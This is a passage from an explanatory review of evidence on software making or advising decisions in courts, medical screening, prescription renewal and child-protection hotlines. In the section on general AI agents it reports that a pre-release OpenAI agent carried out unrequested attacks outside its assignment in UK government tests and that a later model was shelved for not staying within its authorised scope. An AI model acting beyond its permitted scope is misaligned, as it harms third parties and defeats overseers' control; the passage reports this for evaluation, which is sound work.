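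The mistakes were concentrated among the defendants with the highest and lowest predicted risk, because judges reacted too little to the difference between them. So Rambachan simulated two reforms for the judges who made such mistakes. If the algorithm takes over only at the two extremes, the results are never worse than the judges' own and can be up to 20% better, on a measure that combines missed court dates with the share of people in jail. If it takes over all of those judges' cases, the result depends on how much weight each of the two gets, and for some weights it is up to 25% worse. (Both figures refer to the worst outcome consistent with the data.)

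This is good evidence for replacing judges on some cases but much weaker evidence for replacing them on all cases. Judges may have information that the algorithm lacks about cases in the middle of the range, where the records contain little useful information.

### Software that settles cases now

Medicine has gone further than the courts in letting software decide alone. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration authorised a system then called IDx-DR, which checks people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software's result is either a referral to an eye specialist or an instruction to come back in a year, and no doctor has to look at the photographs first. If the photographs are too poor to read, the software gives no result and the patient needs another examination.

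In the trial behind the authorisation, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. It detected about 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. If 1,000 patients used it and 100 of them had more than mild disease, the software would refer about 177 people to a specialist, 90 of them unnecessarily, and would tell about 13 people who need a specialist to wait a year. A specialist might have caught some of those 13. But many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination, so some patients would otherwise have no examination.

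This system decides entirely on its own only when its answer is negative, because a positive answer goes to a person who can correct it.

#### Breast screening

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every breast screening scan. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software decided how many would read each one. It scored scans from 1 to 10, and those that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading.

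Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists did 44% less reading and detected 29% more cancers in the group screened with the software. Ordinary double reading takes 200 readings for every 100 women. A 44% cut leaves 112, so only about 12 women in 100 had a second reader.

The main worry about using fewer readers is that screening will miss interval cancers, the ones doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cancers compared with 93. The rate was 12% lower with the software, but a difference of 11 cancers among so many women may be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to check that the new arrangement was no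 worse, and the result met that standard.

MASAI did not test whether software could clear a scan that nobody reads, because a radiologist read every one. The same is true of PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, 260,739 of whom had software-supported screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes software that marked scans it classified with high confidence as normal and had a "safety net" for those it classified with high confidence as suspicious. It offered no prediction for scans in between. Two radiologists still shared the reading.

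*Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease* reports that radiologists using software detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, a rate 17.6% higher than without it, and that fewer women had to come back for further tests. PRAIM wasn't a randomised trial, so part of the difference could come from which scans the radiologists chose to read with the software. Still, it covered ordinary practice at 12 sites with 119 radiologists, so the benefit is less likely to depend on a few enthusiasts.

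The closest evidence on replacing a reader outright comes from a simulation with British records. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms and followed the women's records for 39 months to count cancers that surfaced later. The software identified 54.1% of the women who had cancer, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the reader. Replacing the second reader with the software would have cut reading time by 32% and increased cancer detection by 17.7%.

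The researchers then ran the software at 12 working sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new cases differed from the old ones, and the threshold needed recalibrating. A hospital that had replaced its second reader right after the successful test would have used the wrong threshold, and without that reader it might not have noticed for a long time.

#### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah went further and gave software legal authority to renew prescriptions. Under an agreement with Doctronic, a chatbot can renew prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written. The patient answers questions online, the software checks the prescription history, and a renewal can go directly to the pharmacy. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the scheme covers 190 common medicines and excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injections. According to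 the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't technically allow this. Utah waived the requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to step in.

The software does not yet decide alone everywhere. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and only after that does the software act without them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results from the first five months, when doctors were still checking every recommendation. For every 1,000 requests, the figures work out as follows:

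| Software's recommendation | Requests | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65, where the doctor wanted more information, such as lab results |
| Pass to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87, where the doctor thought the software too cautious |

Without the doctors, those 65 renewals would have gone to the pharmacy. The 65 patients would not necessarily have been harmed, because a doctor can want a lab result without having found a problem. But the doctors agreed with the system far less often than the 99.2% that Doctronic reported to the state, a figure from the company's own review of 500 urgent-care cases.

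The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If it didn't ask about a rash, the reviewing doctor wouldn't hear about one, and the two would agree. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that patients who come in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then works out whether the medicine is causing it. The 91% agreement on renewals can't measure how often the software misses such symptoms.

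A review of 250 cases is also too small to rule out rare serious errors. If doctors find none in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none in 250 cases. Over 10,000 renewals, a 1.2% rate would mean about 120 serious errors.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the state's agreement to pilot AI prescription software only after it had taken effect, and in April it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state replied that doctors were checking everything in the first phase and that the software could not start new prescriptions or change treatment plans. In July the board still wanted the pilot stopped (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). Michelle Mello, a health-policy scholar at Stanford, raised a separate concern that a vendor may substantially change the software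 after a state accepts it, with much less scrutiny than the first version received.

#### Government services in the United Arab Emirates

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to run half of its government services on AI agents within two years. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through a series of steps, such as searching records, filling in forms and sending messages. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, who oppose the plan, quote the government's description of a system that "analyzes, decides, executes, and improves in real time." They say it does this without human intervention, so it would settle whole cases, and they mention no cases that go to a person.

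The plan is too new to have a track record, but older systems show how much damage an unchecked system can do before anyone stops it. A Dutch system wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because it treated dual nationality as a risk factor. In Arkansas and Idaho, algorithms took over from nurses in setting hours of home care and cut some disabled people's care by 20% to 50%. These cases are less useful for predicting how well the new agents will work, since the older systems did one narrow job badly and the agents are a different technology.

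### How reliable are general AI agents?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures agents by their time horizon. A model has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring longer horizons.

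These are very large gains in a short time, but the measure allows the agent to fail half its tasks. An office that processes benefit claims needs a much lower failure rate. An agent is also less reliable over a whole case than at each step. If it handles a claim in 20 steps, gets each one right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, it will get about 18 claims in 100 wrong.

An agent may depend on human supervision even when it succeeds. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

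Agents can also go beyond what they were told to do. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the agent completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, and a hacking exercise is more likely to prompt this behaviour than work in a benefits office, so the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower. The same month, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

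### What exactly is out of reach?

A human decision-maker's job differs from one decision to another, and software is much closer to doing some parts of it than others. This complicates the argument, often made in defense of human decision-makers, that no machine can do the whole job.

Software already predicts some recorded outcomes as well as people do, or better, including parole outcomes, college grades, missed court dates in New York and cancers on mammograms. The review of diagnostic rules found that it doesn't do so everywhere. The record can also be a poor measure of what matters. For example, whether someone is rearrested depends partly on where the police patrol.

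The eye-screening software rarely has to look for missing facts, because a retinal photograph contains nearly everything the screening decision needs. Utah's chatbot can find some missing facts by asking the patient questions, and it passes on requests that need new lab work. But it can only notice that a fact is missing if it already checks for that fact, and the trial results don't show how often it overlooks others. A hotline screener has to do much more, since she may need to ask a teacher a question that nobody thought of in advance.

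A chatbot can change its answer in response to what someone types, which a score on a screen can't do. Whether that counts as hearing the person is partly a legal question. Where European law gives people the right to reach a human, no software can satisfy it, however well it responds. For some other decisions, hardly anyone would ask for a hearing. For example, a woman whose scan looks normal has no argument to put to the radiologist.

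Simple formulas make the reasons for a decision clearer than most people do. A prisoner in Burgess's study could have learned exactly which of the 21 facts counted against him, and the psychiatrists could not have been nearly so precise. At the other extreme, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that nobody, not even its creators, could fully explain the Arkansas system. A language model can write fluent reasons for any result, but they may not describe how the model reached it.

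A system trusted to decide alone must stay within its authority. The eye-screening software cannot exceed its role, because it can only refer a patient, send them away for a year or reject the photographs. Utah can enforce many of its chatbot's limits with a list of permitted medicines. Evidence from Britain and from OpenAI itself suggests that general agents don't meet this condition yet.

These last two systems also differ in what they can find out. The hotline's risk score can't call the school or question a neighbour. Software that did the screener's whole job would have to be an agent that could do both and decide what to ask next. The hotline would have to give that agent broad access and a lot of freedom to act. Agents have overstepped under those conditions, which the risk score can't do.

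## Do people decide better when a tool advises them?

When software can do only part of a decision-maker's job, most organisations give its output to a person who does the rest. Whether this improves decisions depends on what the organisation would do otherwise. A hotline without software needs to know whether screeners decide better with a score than without one, while a hotline that could let the score decide needs to know whether screeners who see it do better than the score alone. The studies that compared formulas with experts answer neither question, because the experts never saw the formula's answer.

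### One judge, with and without a score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues believe their trial was the first of its kind. Soon after an arrest, a judge there chooses between a signature bond, which lets the person leave without paying anything, and cash bail, which requires a deposit first.

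The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail. The researchers showed the judge the scores and the recommendation in a random half of cases. In the other half, they calculated the recommendation but did not show it to the judge.

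Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of those in the trial. Their counts work out as follows:

| | Judge without the score (943 cases) | Judge with the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

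The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation 70% of the time when the judge had not seen it. Seeing it raised the match by only 5.6 points, and the judge set cash bail about as often as before. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly report the 70% as how often judges who saw the score followed it.

A randomised trial can show whether the few decisions that changed got better, even though the labels are selective. Nobody knows how the people on cash bail would have behaved with a signature bond, but the two halves of the trial can still be compared. Suppose each half had 1,000 defendants, and the judge gave 750 of them signature bonds. Without the score, 150 of the 750 miss court and 600 return. With the score, 140 miss court and 610 return. So the judge made ten fewer mistaken releases with the score.

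The judge must also have set unnecessary cash bail ten fewer times with the score. Because the defendants were split at random, both halves contain about the same number of people who would return if released, say *T*. Without the score, *T* − 600 of them got unnecessary cash bail, and with the score *T* − 610 did. The difference is ten whatever *T* is. We don't know the total number of errors in either half, but the judge made 20 fewer with the score.

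In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no detectable change in the judge's error rates for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They describe the estimates as relatively precise, so a large benefit is unlikely.

They also estimated what would have happened if the formula had decided alone. No group in the trial was handled that way, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. The formula would have set cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did, and it did not clearly make fewer mistaken releases. For new violent crimes, the judge did better than the formula if a needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a mistaken release. For missed court dates, it would have to be at least 1.63 times as bad. They tried every ratio from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data showed the formula to be better. They also asked the language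 model Llama 3 to decide the same cases from the same facts, and it too was harsher than the judge.

Part of this result comes from the formula's threshold. Only 18% of people in the data missed court, 25% committed a new crime and 5% a new violent one, so any rule that sets cash bail for more than a third of them will often do so needlessly. If the county raised the threshold, the formula would look less harsh even with the same scores. The trial's evidence on advice is also narrow because it evaluated one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out in *Better Together?*.

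### Judges who override

A researcher who wants to separate a judge's skill from her strictness has to compare her with software that releases the same share of defendants. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) makes this comparison in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where courts had given judges risk scores since the mid-2000s. The version of the tool in the study recommended detention for about 16% of defendants, and judges could override it for any reason. They released more than half of the people it recommended detaining, and detained about 12% of those it recommended releasing.

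Suppose a judge releases 80% of her defendants, and 18% of those commit misconduct, which here means missing court or being arrested again. Researchers want to estimate the misconduct rate if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. She jailed some of those people, so her records don't show how they would have behaved if released. But the city assigns cases to judges roughly at random, and other judges released more of the same low-scoring group. One released 85% of the group and saw 13% misconduct among those released, and another released 95% and saw 15%. Extending that line to a judge who releases the whole group gives an estimated rate of 16%, so the first judge's overrides raised the misconduct rate by about two percentage points.

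Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm and found that 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The 90% figure depends on using the line. With only best-case and worst-case assumptions about the people in jail, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The researchers got results close to 90% with several other ways of drawing the line, and with each kind of misconduct taken separately, which makes the figure more believable.

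The study also compares judges with the algorithm alone. Every judge saw the recommendations, so we can't tell from the study how they would have decided without them. The recommendations did affect their decisions, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detain. The typical judge may well have decided better with the tool than without it, but still worse than the tool alone.

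The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put much more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant had money to pay, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic facts such as race. In the court records, the worse judges reacted too strongly to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

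A court that wanted to let only the skilled judges override the recommendation would have trouble identifying them in advance. The two groups were similar in age, politics, experience and strictness. The only notable difference was that the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and because the study covered just 62 judges in one city, even that difference might not hold elsewhere.

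Most of what these judges knew about a defendant came from a written report. Besides the scores, it gave details the algorithm didn't use, such as a full description of the charges, where the defendant lived and any aggravating factors a pretrial officer had noted. The judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which was held by video and usually took less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant no questions.

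### Why advice can make the better partner worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, software alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses occurred in tasks where people made decisions, and results were significantly better in tasks where they created something, such as text. The combination beat both when people alone were better than the software, and did worse than the software when the software was better.

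Arithmetic explains much of this pattern. Suppose each case needs a yes or a no, and both errors are equally bad. An override helps only if the tool was wrong, so overriding improves decisions overall only if more than half of the overrides are right. If the tool is right in 80% of cases, a person who overrides at random will be right in 20% of her overrides. If the tool is right in 95% of cases, she will be right in 5%, and she must do ten times better than chance to match the tool. As tools improve, overriding them well gets harder, and an override rate that was sensible last year may now make decisions worse.

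She could avoid that damage by never overriding the tool, but then she would only be copying its answers. She helps only if she can tell when the tool is wrong, and the evidence on whether people can do this conflicts. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, cite a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which child-protection hotline workers were less likely to follow a score that misestimated the risk. They also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

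#### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can also misuse good advice because she doesn't realise how much it overlaps with what she already knows. Suppose that 5% of the children in a certain kind of report would come to harm, so the odds are 1 to 19. A screener reads one family's records and correctly concludes that they triple the odds to 3 to 19, which is a 14% chance of harm. Then she sees a high score from software that used the same records and also tripled the odds. If she treats the score as new evidence and triples the odds again, she gets 9 to 19, or 32%. The right answer is still 14%, because the score adds no new evidence. If the county wants an investigation whenever the chance exceeds 20%, she will wrongly send an investigator to the family.

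In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz varied whether radiologists saw a software tool's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical background. Seeing the background improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but seeing the predictions did not on average. They gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading of the scan, and did not account for the software having read the same scan. The researchers concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the software, rather than to both.

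#### Doctors with a chatbot

Doctors can ask a language model questions, which they can't do with a bare number, but access to one did not clearly improve their reasoning in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a randomised trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and their usual reference material, and others with only the reference material. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% for the quality of their reasoning, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

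The doctors had good advice available but gained almost nothing from it. This may be partly because they had no training in using the model, whereas the researchers had carefully written the instructions it followed when it worked alone. The cases were also complete written summaries, which suit a language model. At a bedside, someone first has to find out what belongs in the summary. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but doctors using a more accurate model would still need to know when to believe it.

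### Child protection, where the person knows more

Hotline workers have important information that the software lacks, because they can read the new allegation and the software uses only the family's history. Grimon and Mills ran their trial of 4,681 referrals in a county whose hotline sends most referrals to a team of about five workers the next weekday morning. The team reads the allegation, looks up the family's history, and decides whether to send an investigator. For randomly selected families, the team could also look at a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. This was optional, but the teams looked at the score in at least 73% of decisions.

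The researchers then linked the children to hospital records, which the child-protection agency doesn't control. Children were 21% less likely to enter hospital with an injury when the team had the score. An earlier version of the paper gave 29%, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The gains were largest among the worst-harmed 1% of children and in complex referrals where the workers had expressed doubt.

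With the score, the teams investigated more of the children who would later come to harm and fewer of those in better health. They investigated about the same share of families as without it, and they didn't investigate more of the high scorers. If workers had improved by obeying the score, they should have investigated more high scorers.

Grimon and Mills suggest that the score measures how much danger a child is in, while the team has to work out how much an investigation would help. For example, an investigator might add nothing for a family with a score of 19 that a social worker already visits every week, but a family with a score of 9 might need one today because the father has just moved back in. The score summarises the history, so the team can spend more time discussing what has changed. In the researchers' analysis of the teams' written notes, teams with the score wrote more about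 family structure and recent changes, which supports this explanation.

They also estimate that workers with the score did better than the score alone would have. This estimate is less certain than the hospital result because the researchers had to calculate what the software would have decided. The law and practical difficulties prevented them from letting it decide for any families.

Wildeman's study of caseworkers' meeting transcripts gives less reason to expect such a benefit. It covered 207 referrals in Douglas County, Colorado, where a similar tool had just come into use. The staff spent about 12 minutes on each referral and looked at the score only after they had discussed the case and reached an initial view. Wildeman and his co-authors found just two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and no significant association between scores and decisions. When the score agreed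 with their view, the staff said that it "makes sense" and moved on, and some made a game of guessing the score.

When a team sees the score may explain some of the difference. A team that sees it while still working through the history can use it to decide what to discuss, while a team that has already reached a view mostly uses it to check the answer. This is a guess, because nobody has randomly varied the timing in these offices. The Douglas County staff knew that researchers were recording them, and the transcripts come from the tool's early days. The recordings were part of a randomised trial of the tool, which could not reliably detect effects on children, partly because of the pandemic.

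Advice changed decisions much more directly in Northampton County. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months, in which supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later referrals for maltreatment fell. This is encouraging, though fewer referrals are weaker evidence that children are safer than fewer injuries. A child who has moved to a foster home may be reported less often because the people who used to report her family no longer see her.

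Both trials suggest that scores can help child-protection workers, but apparently in different ways. In one county the workers seem to have thought about different things, and in the other they did more for the children the score ranked highest. An agency that bought the same kind of tool couldn't be sure which effect to expect, or whether almost nothing would change, as in Douglas County.

### Two scores for the same applicant

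If people barely respond to a tool, its errors do less damage. Lee and colleagues tested whether admissions officers at a selective American university responded to a tool's scores in the 2021–22 cycle. They built two models using the same method but slightly different past data, and the models predicted about equally well whether the university would admit an applicant. The models' scores, on a ten-point scale, differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was about 1.5 points. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see.

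An applicant whose two scores were 5 and 8 was equally likely to be shown to officers as a 5 or an 8, with the rest of the file unchanged. The university admitted 4.4% of applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be chance (*p* = 0.21). Admission rates rose steeply with the score, but mainly because the score predicted whom the officers would have liked anyway.

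Lee and colleagues conclude that arbitrary differences between models had little effect on the officers' decisions. That is reasonable, but the data are also consistent with a modest effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and 1.1 points would be more than a quarter of the 4.0% admission rate. An applicant whose chance of admission fell that much because a model was trained on one year's data rather than another's would have a legitimate complaint.

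All the officers saw some score, so the experiment doesn't test whether advice improved their choices. An officer who ignores a bad score will probably ignore a good one too, unless she can tell them apart. The university asked officers to use the scores to decide what to read first and to notice strong applicants they might otherwise miss, and it never used a score to advance or reject anyone automatically. The officers' indifference could therefore mean that they were following instructions.

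### Does reliance grow?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges come to lean on a tool's advice over time. In the studies they review, judges often override risk scores, and the scores have modest effects at most on decisions. They cite work by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on sentencing in Virginia, where the influence of a risk score declined over time. They think this should calm fears that such tools cause automation bias, but they call for studies that follow judges for longer.

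Judges in the mid-Atlantic city had worked with risk scores for a decade or more by the time Angelova and colleagues studied them, and they still released more than half of the people whom the tool recommended detaining. This is some further evidence that reliance does not always grow with familiarity.

Frequent overrides don't rule out automation bias, though. A judge can override the tool in the wrong cases and follow it when the evidence in front of her contradicts it. Counting overrides also doesn't show how much a recommendation sways close decisions. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which some bail cases came with an algorithmic recommendation and others did not. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. She suggests that the recommendation let judges share the blame for mistakes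 with the algorithm. That is the same pressure as in the hotline's override form, but here it favours release.

The argument that people come to rely more on these tools comes mainly from offices where staff have less time and independence than judges do. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper on American child protection, uses national data from 2010 to 2023 to compare agencies before and after they adopted screening algorithms with agencies that hadn't adopted them. Adoption didn't increase the number of investigations, but investigators confirmed maltreatment in a substantially smaller share of cases. The paper's explanation is that workers under time pressure default to the algorithm's recommendation, and that their job shifts from analysing cases to checking the software's output and handling exceptions.

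Fewer confirmations could mean that screeners were sending investigators to the wrong families, which the argument depends on, or that investigators had stopped confirming allegations on thin evidence. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, also found a fall in confirmations, but of only about 1%, after 121 counties in eight states began using such tools during investigations. The fall was concentrated among children at relatively low risk, which fits the second explanation better. Neither study measured whether individual workers followed the scores more over time.

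The cases of near-total deference described earlier, such as the Polish clerks who changed fewer than one result in 100, don't show that deference grows either, since the clerks may have deferred from the start. The clerks were also short of time and afraid of their supervisors, problems that judges mostly don't have. Judges have status and a tradition of deciding for themselves, and in the mid-Atlantic city they didn't have to justify overrides to a superior. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion may therefore be right about judges but a poor guide to a benefits office or an insurer.

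Organisations often buy a tool to handle more cases with the same staff, which can leave workers less time for each case. If a hotline's workers spend 12 minutes on a referral in the first year and five in the third, they could follow the score more often without trusting it more. To separate the effect of having less time from that of growing trust, researchers would need several years of before-and-after records like Allegheny County's, along with the time each worker spent on each case.

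## Do human overrides make outcomes fairer?

People may override a tool well for one group and badly for another. Suppose the invented hotline uses a tool that recommends either "investigate" or "close". The hotline receives 500 reports about families in group A and 500 about families in group B. The recommendation is wrong for 75 families in A and 125 in B, and screeners override 100 recommendations in all.

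| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors | 75 | 125 | 200 |
| Overrides that correct an error | 12 | 45 | 57 |
| Overrides that create an error | 18 | 25 | 43 |
| Errors after overrides | 81 | 105 | 186 |

If both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help only when more than half of them are right. Here 57 of 100 were right, so the total number of errors fell by 14.

The disparity in errors falls from 50 to 24. Most of that reduction comes from better decisions in group B, but the rest comes from group A's error rate rising from 15% to 16.2%. If the screeners had not overridden the tool in group A, the hotline would have made 180 errors, with a gap of 30. The policy with the smallest gap therefore doesn't have the fewest errors, and a family in group A could fairly ask why it should bear the extra errors.

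The screeners were right in 40% of their overrides in group A, compared with 15% if they had chosen at random, so they weren't careless. But the tool had made few errors in that group, which left them few to find.

### When one error is worse than the other

Suppose again that a missed child is four times as bad as a needless visit. A screener who changes "close" to "investigate" gains 4 if she is right and loses 1 if she is wrong, so these overrides help if more than 20% of them are right. If she changes "investigate" to "close", she gains 1 or loses 4, so more than 80% must be right for these overrides to help. If a missed child is *k* times as bad, the two cut-offs are 1/(1 + *k*) and *k*/(1 + *k*).

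| All overrides go towards | Net effect in group A | Net effect in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating | 30 better | 155 better |
| Closing | 60 worse | 55 worse |

The unit here is one needless visit. The 18 bad overrides in group A would be well worth making if they all sent investigators to families. In group B, where screeners were right nearly two times in three, the overrides would do harm if they all closed reports. So we can learn little from the share of overrides that were right until we know whether they sent investigators or closed reports.

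Selective labels prevent a real hotline from filling in the first table. In Allegheny County, a software fault gave researchers a partial substitute.

### A fault in the Allegheny score

After the county launched its tool, some database queries returned zeros for families who did have records, so screeners saw scores that were too low or, less often, too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and studied 11,802 reports on which screeners had a choice.

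Screeners did not simply follow the displayed score. Among families with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened cases for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, and for 15% of the rest. Screeners investigated families who should have had the "mandatory" flag at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

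Screeners were less good at catching errors in the other direction. They investigated 57% of the families the tool had wrongly flagged, compared with 66% of all flagged families. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in a sequel also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, count only 41 wrongly flagged reports, so this small difference may be chance. The researchers see a hint of automation bias, since screeners seemed more likely to investigate when a report was flagged by mistake.

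The sequel compares 10,946 reports after the launch with 12,680 before it, adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Among families with the same recalculated score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for those whose score had been displayed too low as for those whose score had been displayed correctly. Among investigated families, the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened were about 2.8 times as high for those with scores displayed too low.

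The families whose scores were too low therefore seem to have been in more trouble than the corrected score indicated. The fault did not affect families at random, and screeners may have been responding to something alarming in the call without noticing that the score was wrong. This weakens the claim that people can detect a faulty score, but not the claim that screeners acted despite a low one, which matters more for the child.

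De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners did so well because they could still open the county's original records and had learned to screen calls before there was a score. It is unclear whether people hired after the launch would do as well. The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. A list of its inputs might have revealed the false zeros, or it might have led screeners to think they didn't need to open the records.

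### Smaller gaps than the tool alone would produce

Several teams have studied how the Allegheny tool affects the gap between how often the county investigates reports about Black and white children.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the county's decisions after the launch with a rule that would have investigated every case that scored 15 or more. They used 51,750 entries, each recording one child in one report. The county then sent them corrected records, and Stapleton and colleagues repeated the analysis on 35,697 entries. Fogliato and colleagues made a similar comparison, but their rule investigated as many families as the screeners had. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared decisions before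 and after the launch, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019.

| Gap in investigation rates, in percentage points | Screeners before the tool | Tool alone (estimated) | Screeners with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 11.3 | 20 | 9 |
| Stapleton and colleagues, corrected records | 7.8 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | not estimated | 7.6 |

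(The last two teams count a report as Black if it involves at least one Black child, and the others count each child.)

Wherever researchers estimated the tool's own gap, it was much larger than the gap in the screeners' decisions. The comparison on the corrected records isn't quite like for like, because the rule would have selected 58% of children for investigation, while the screeners investigated about 47% of the Black and white children. Fogliato and colleagues avoid that problem and still find a difference of six points. They find a similar pattern for poverty. The tool alone would have selected 65% of reports from poor neighbourhoods and 54% of the others for investigation, while screeners investigated 58% and 57%.

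#### What the screeners did differently

Screeners' decisions had a smaller racial gap than the tool's because the tool gave Black families high scores more often and the screeners decided partly on other grounds. The data don't fit well with the idea that screeners noticed when the tool was harsh on Black families and corrected it. Fogliato and colleagues found that screeners responded to the score in the same way whatever the child's race. At any given score, they were more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child, and this was as true after the tool's launch as before.

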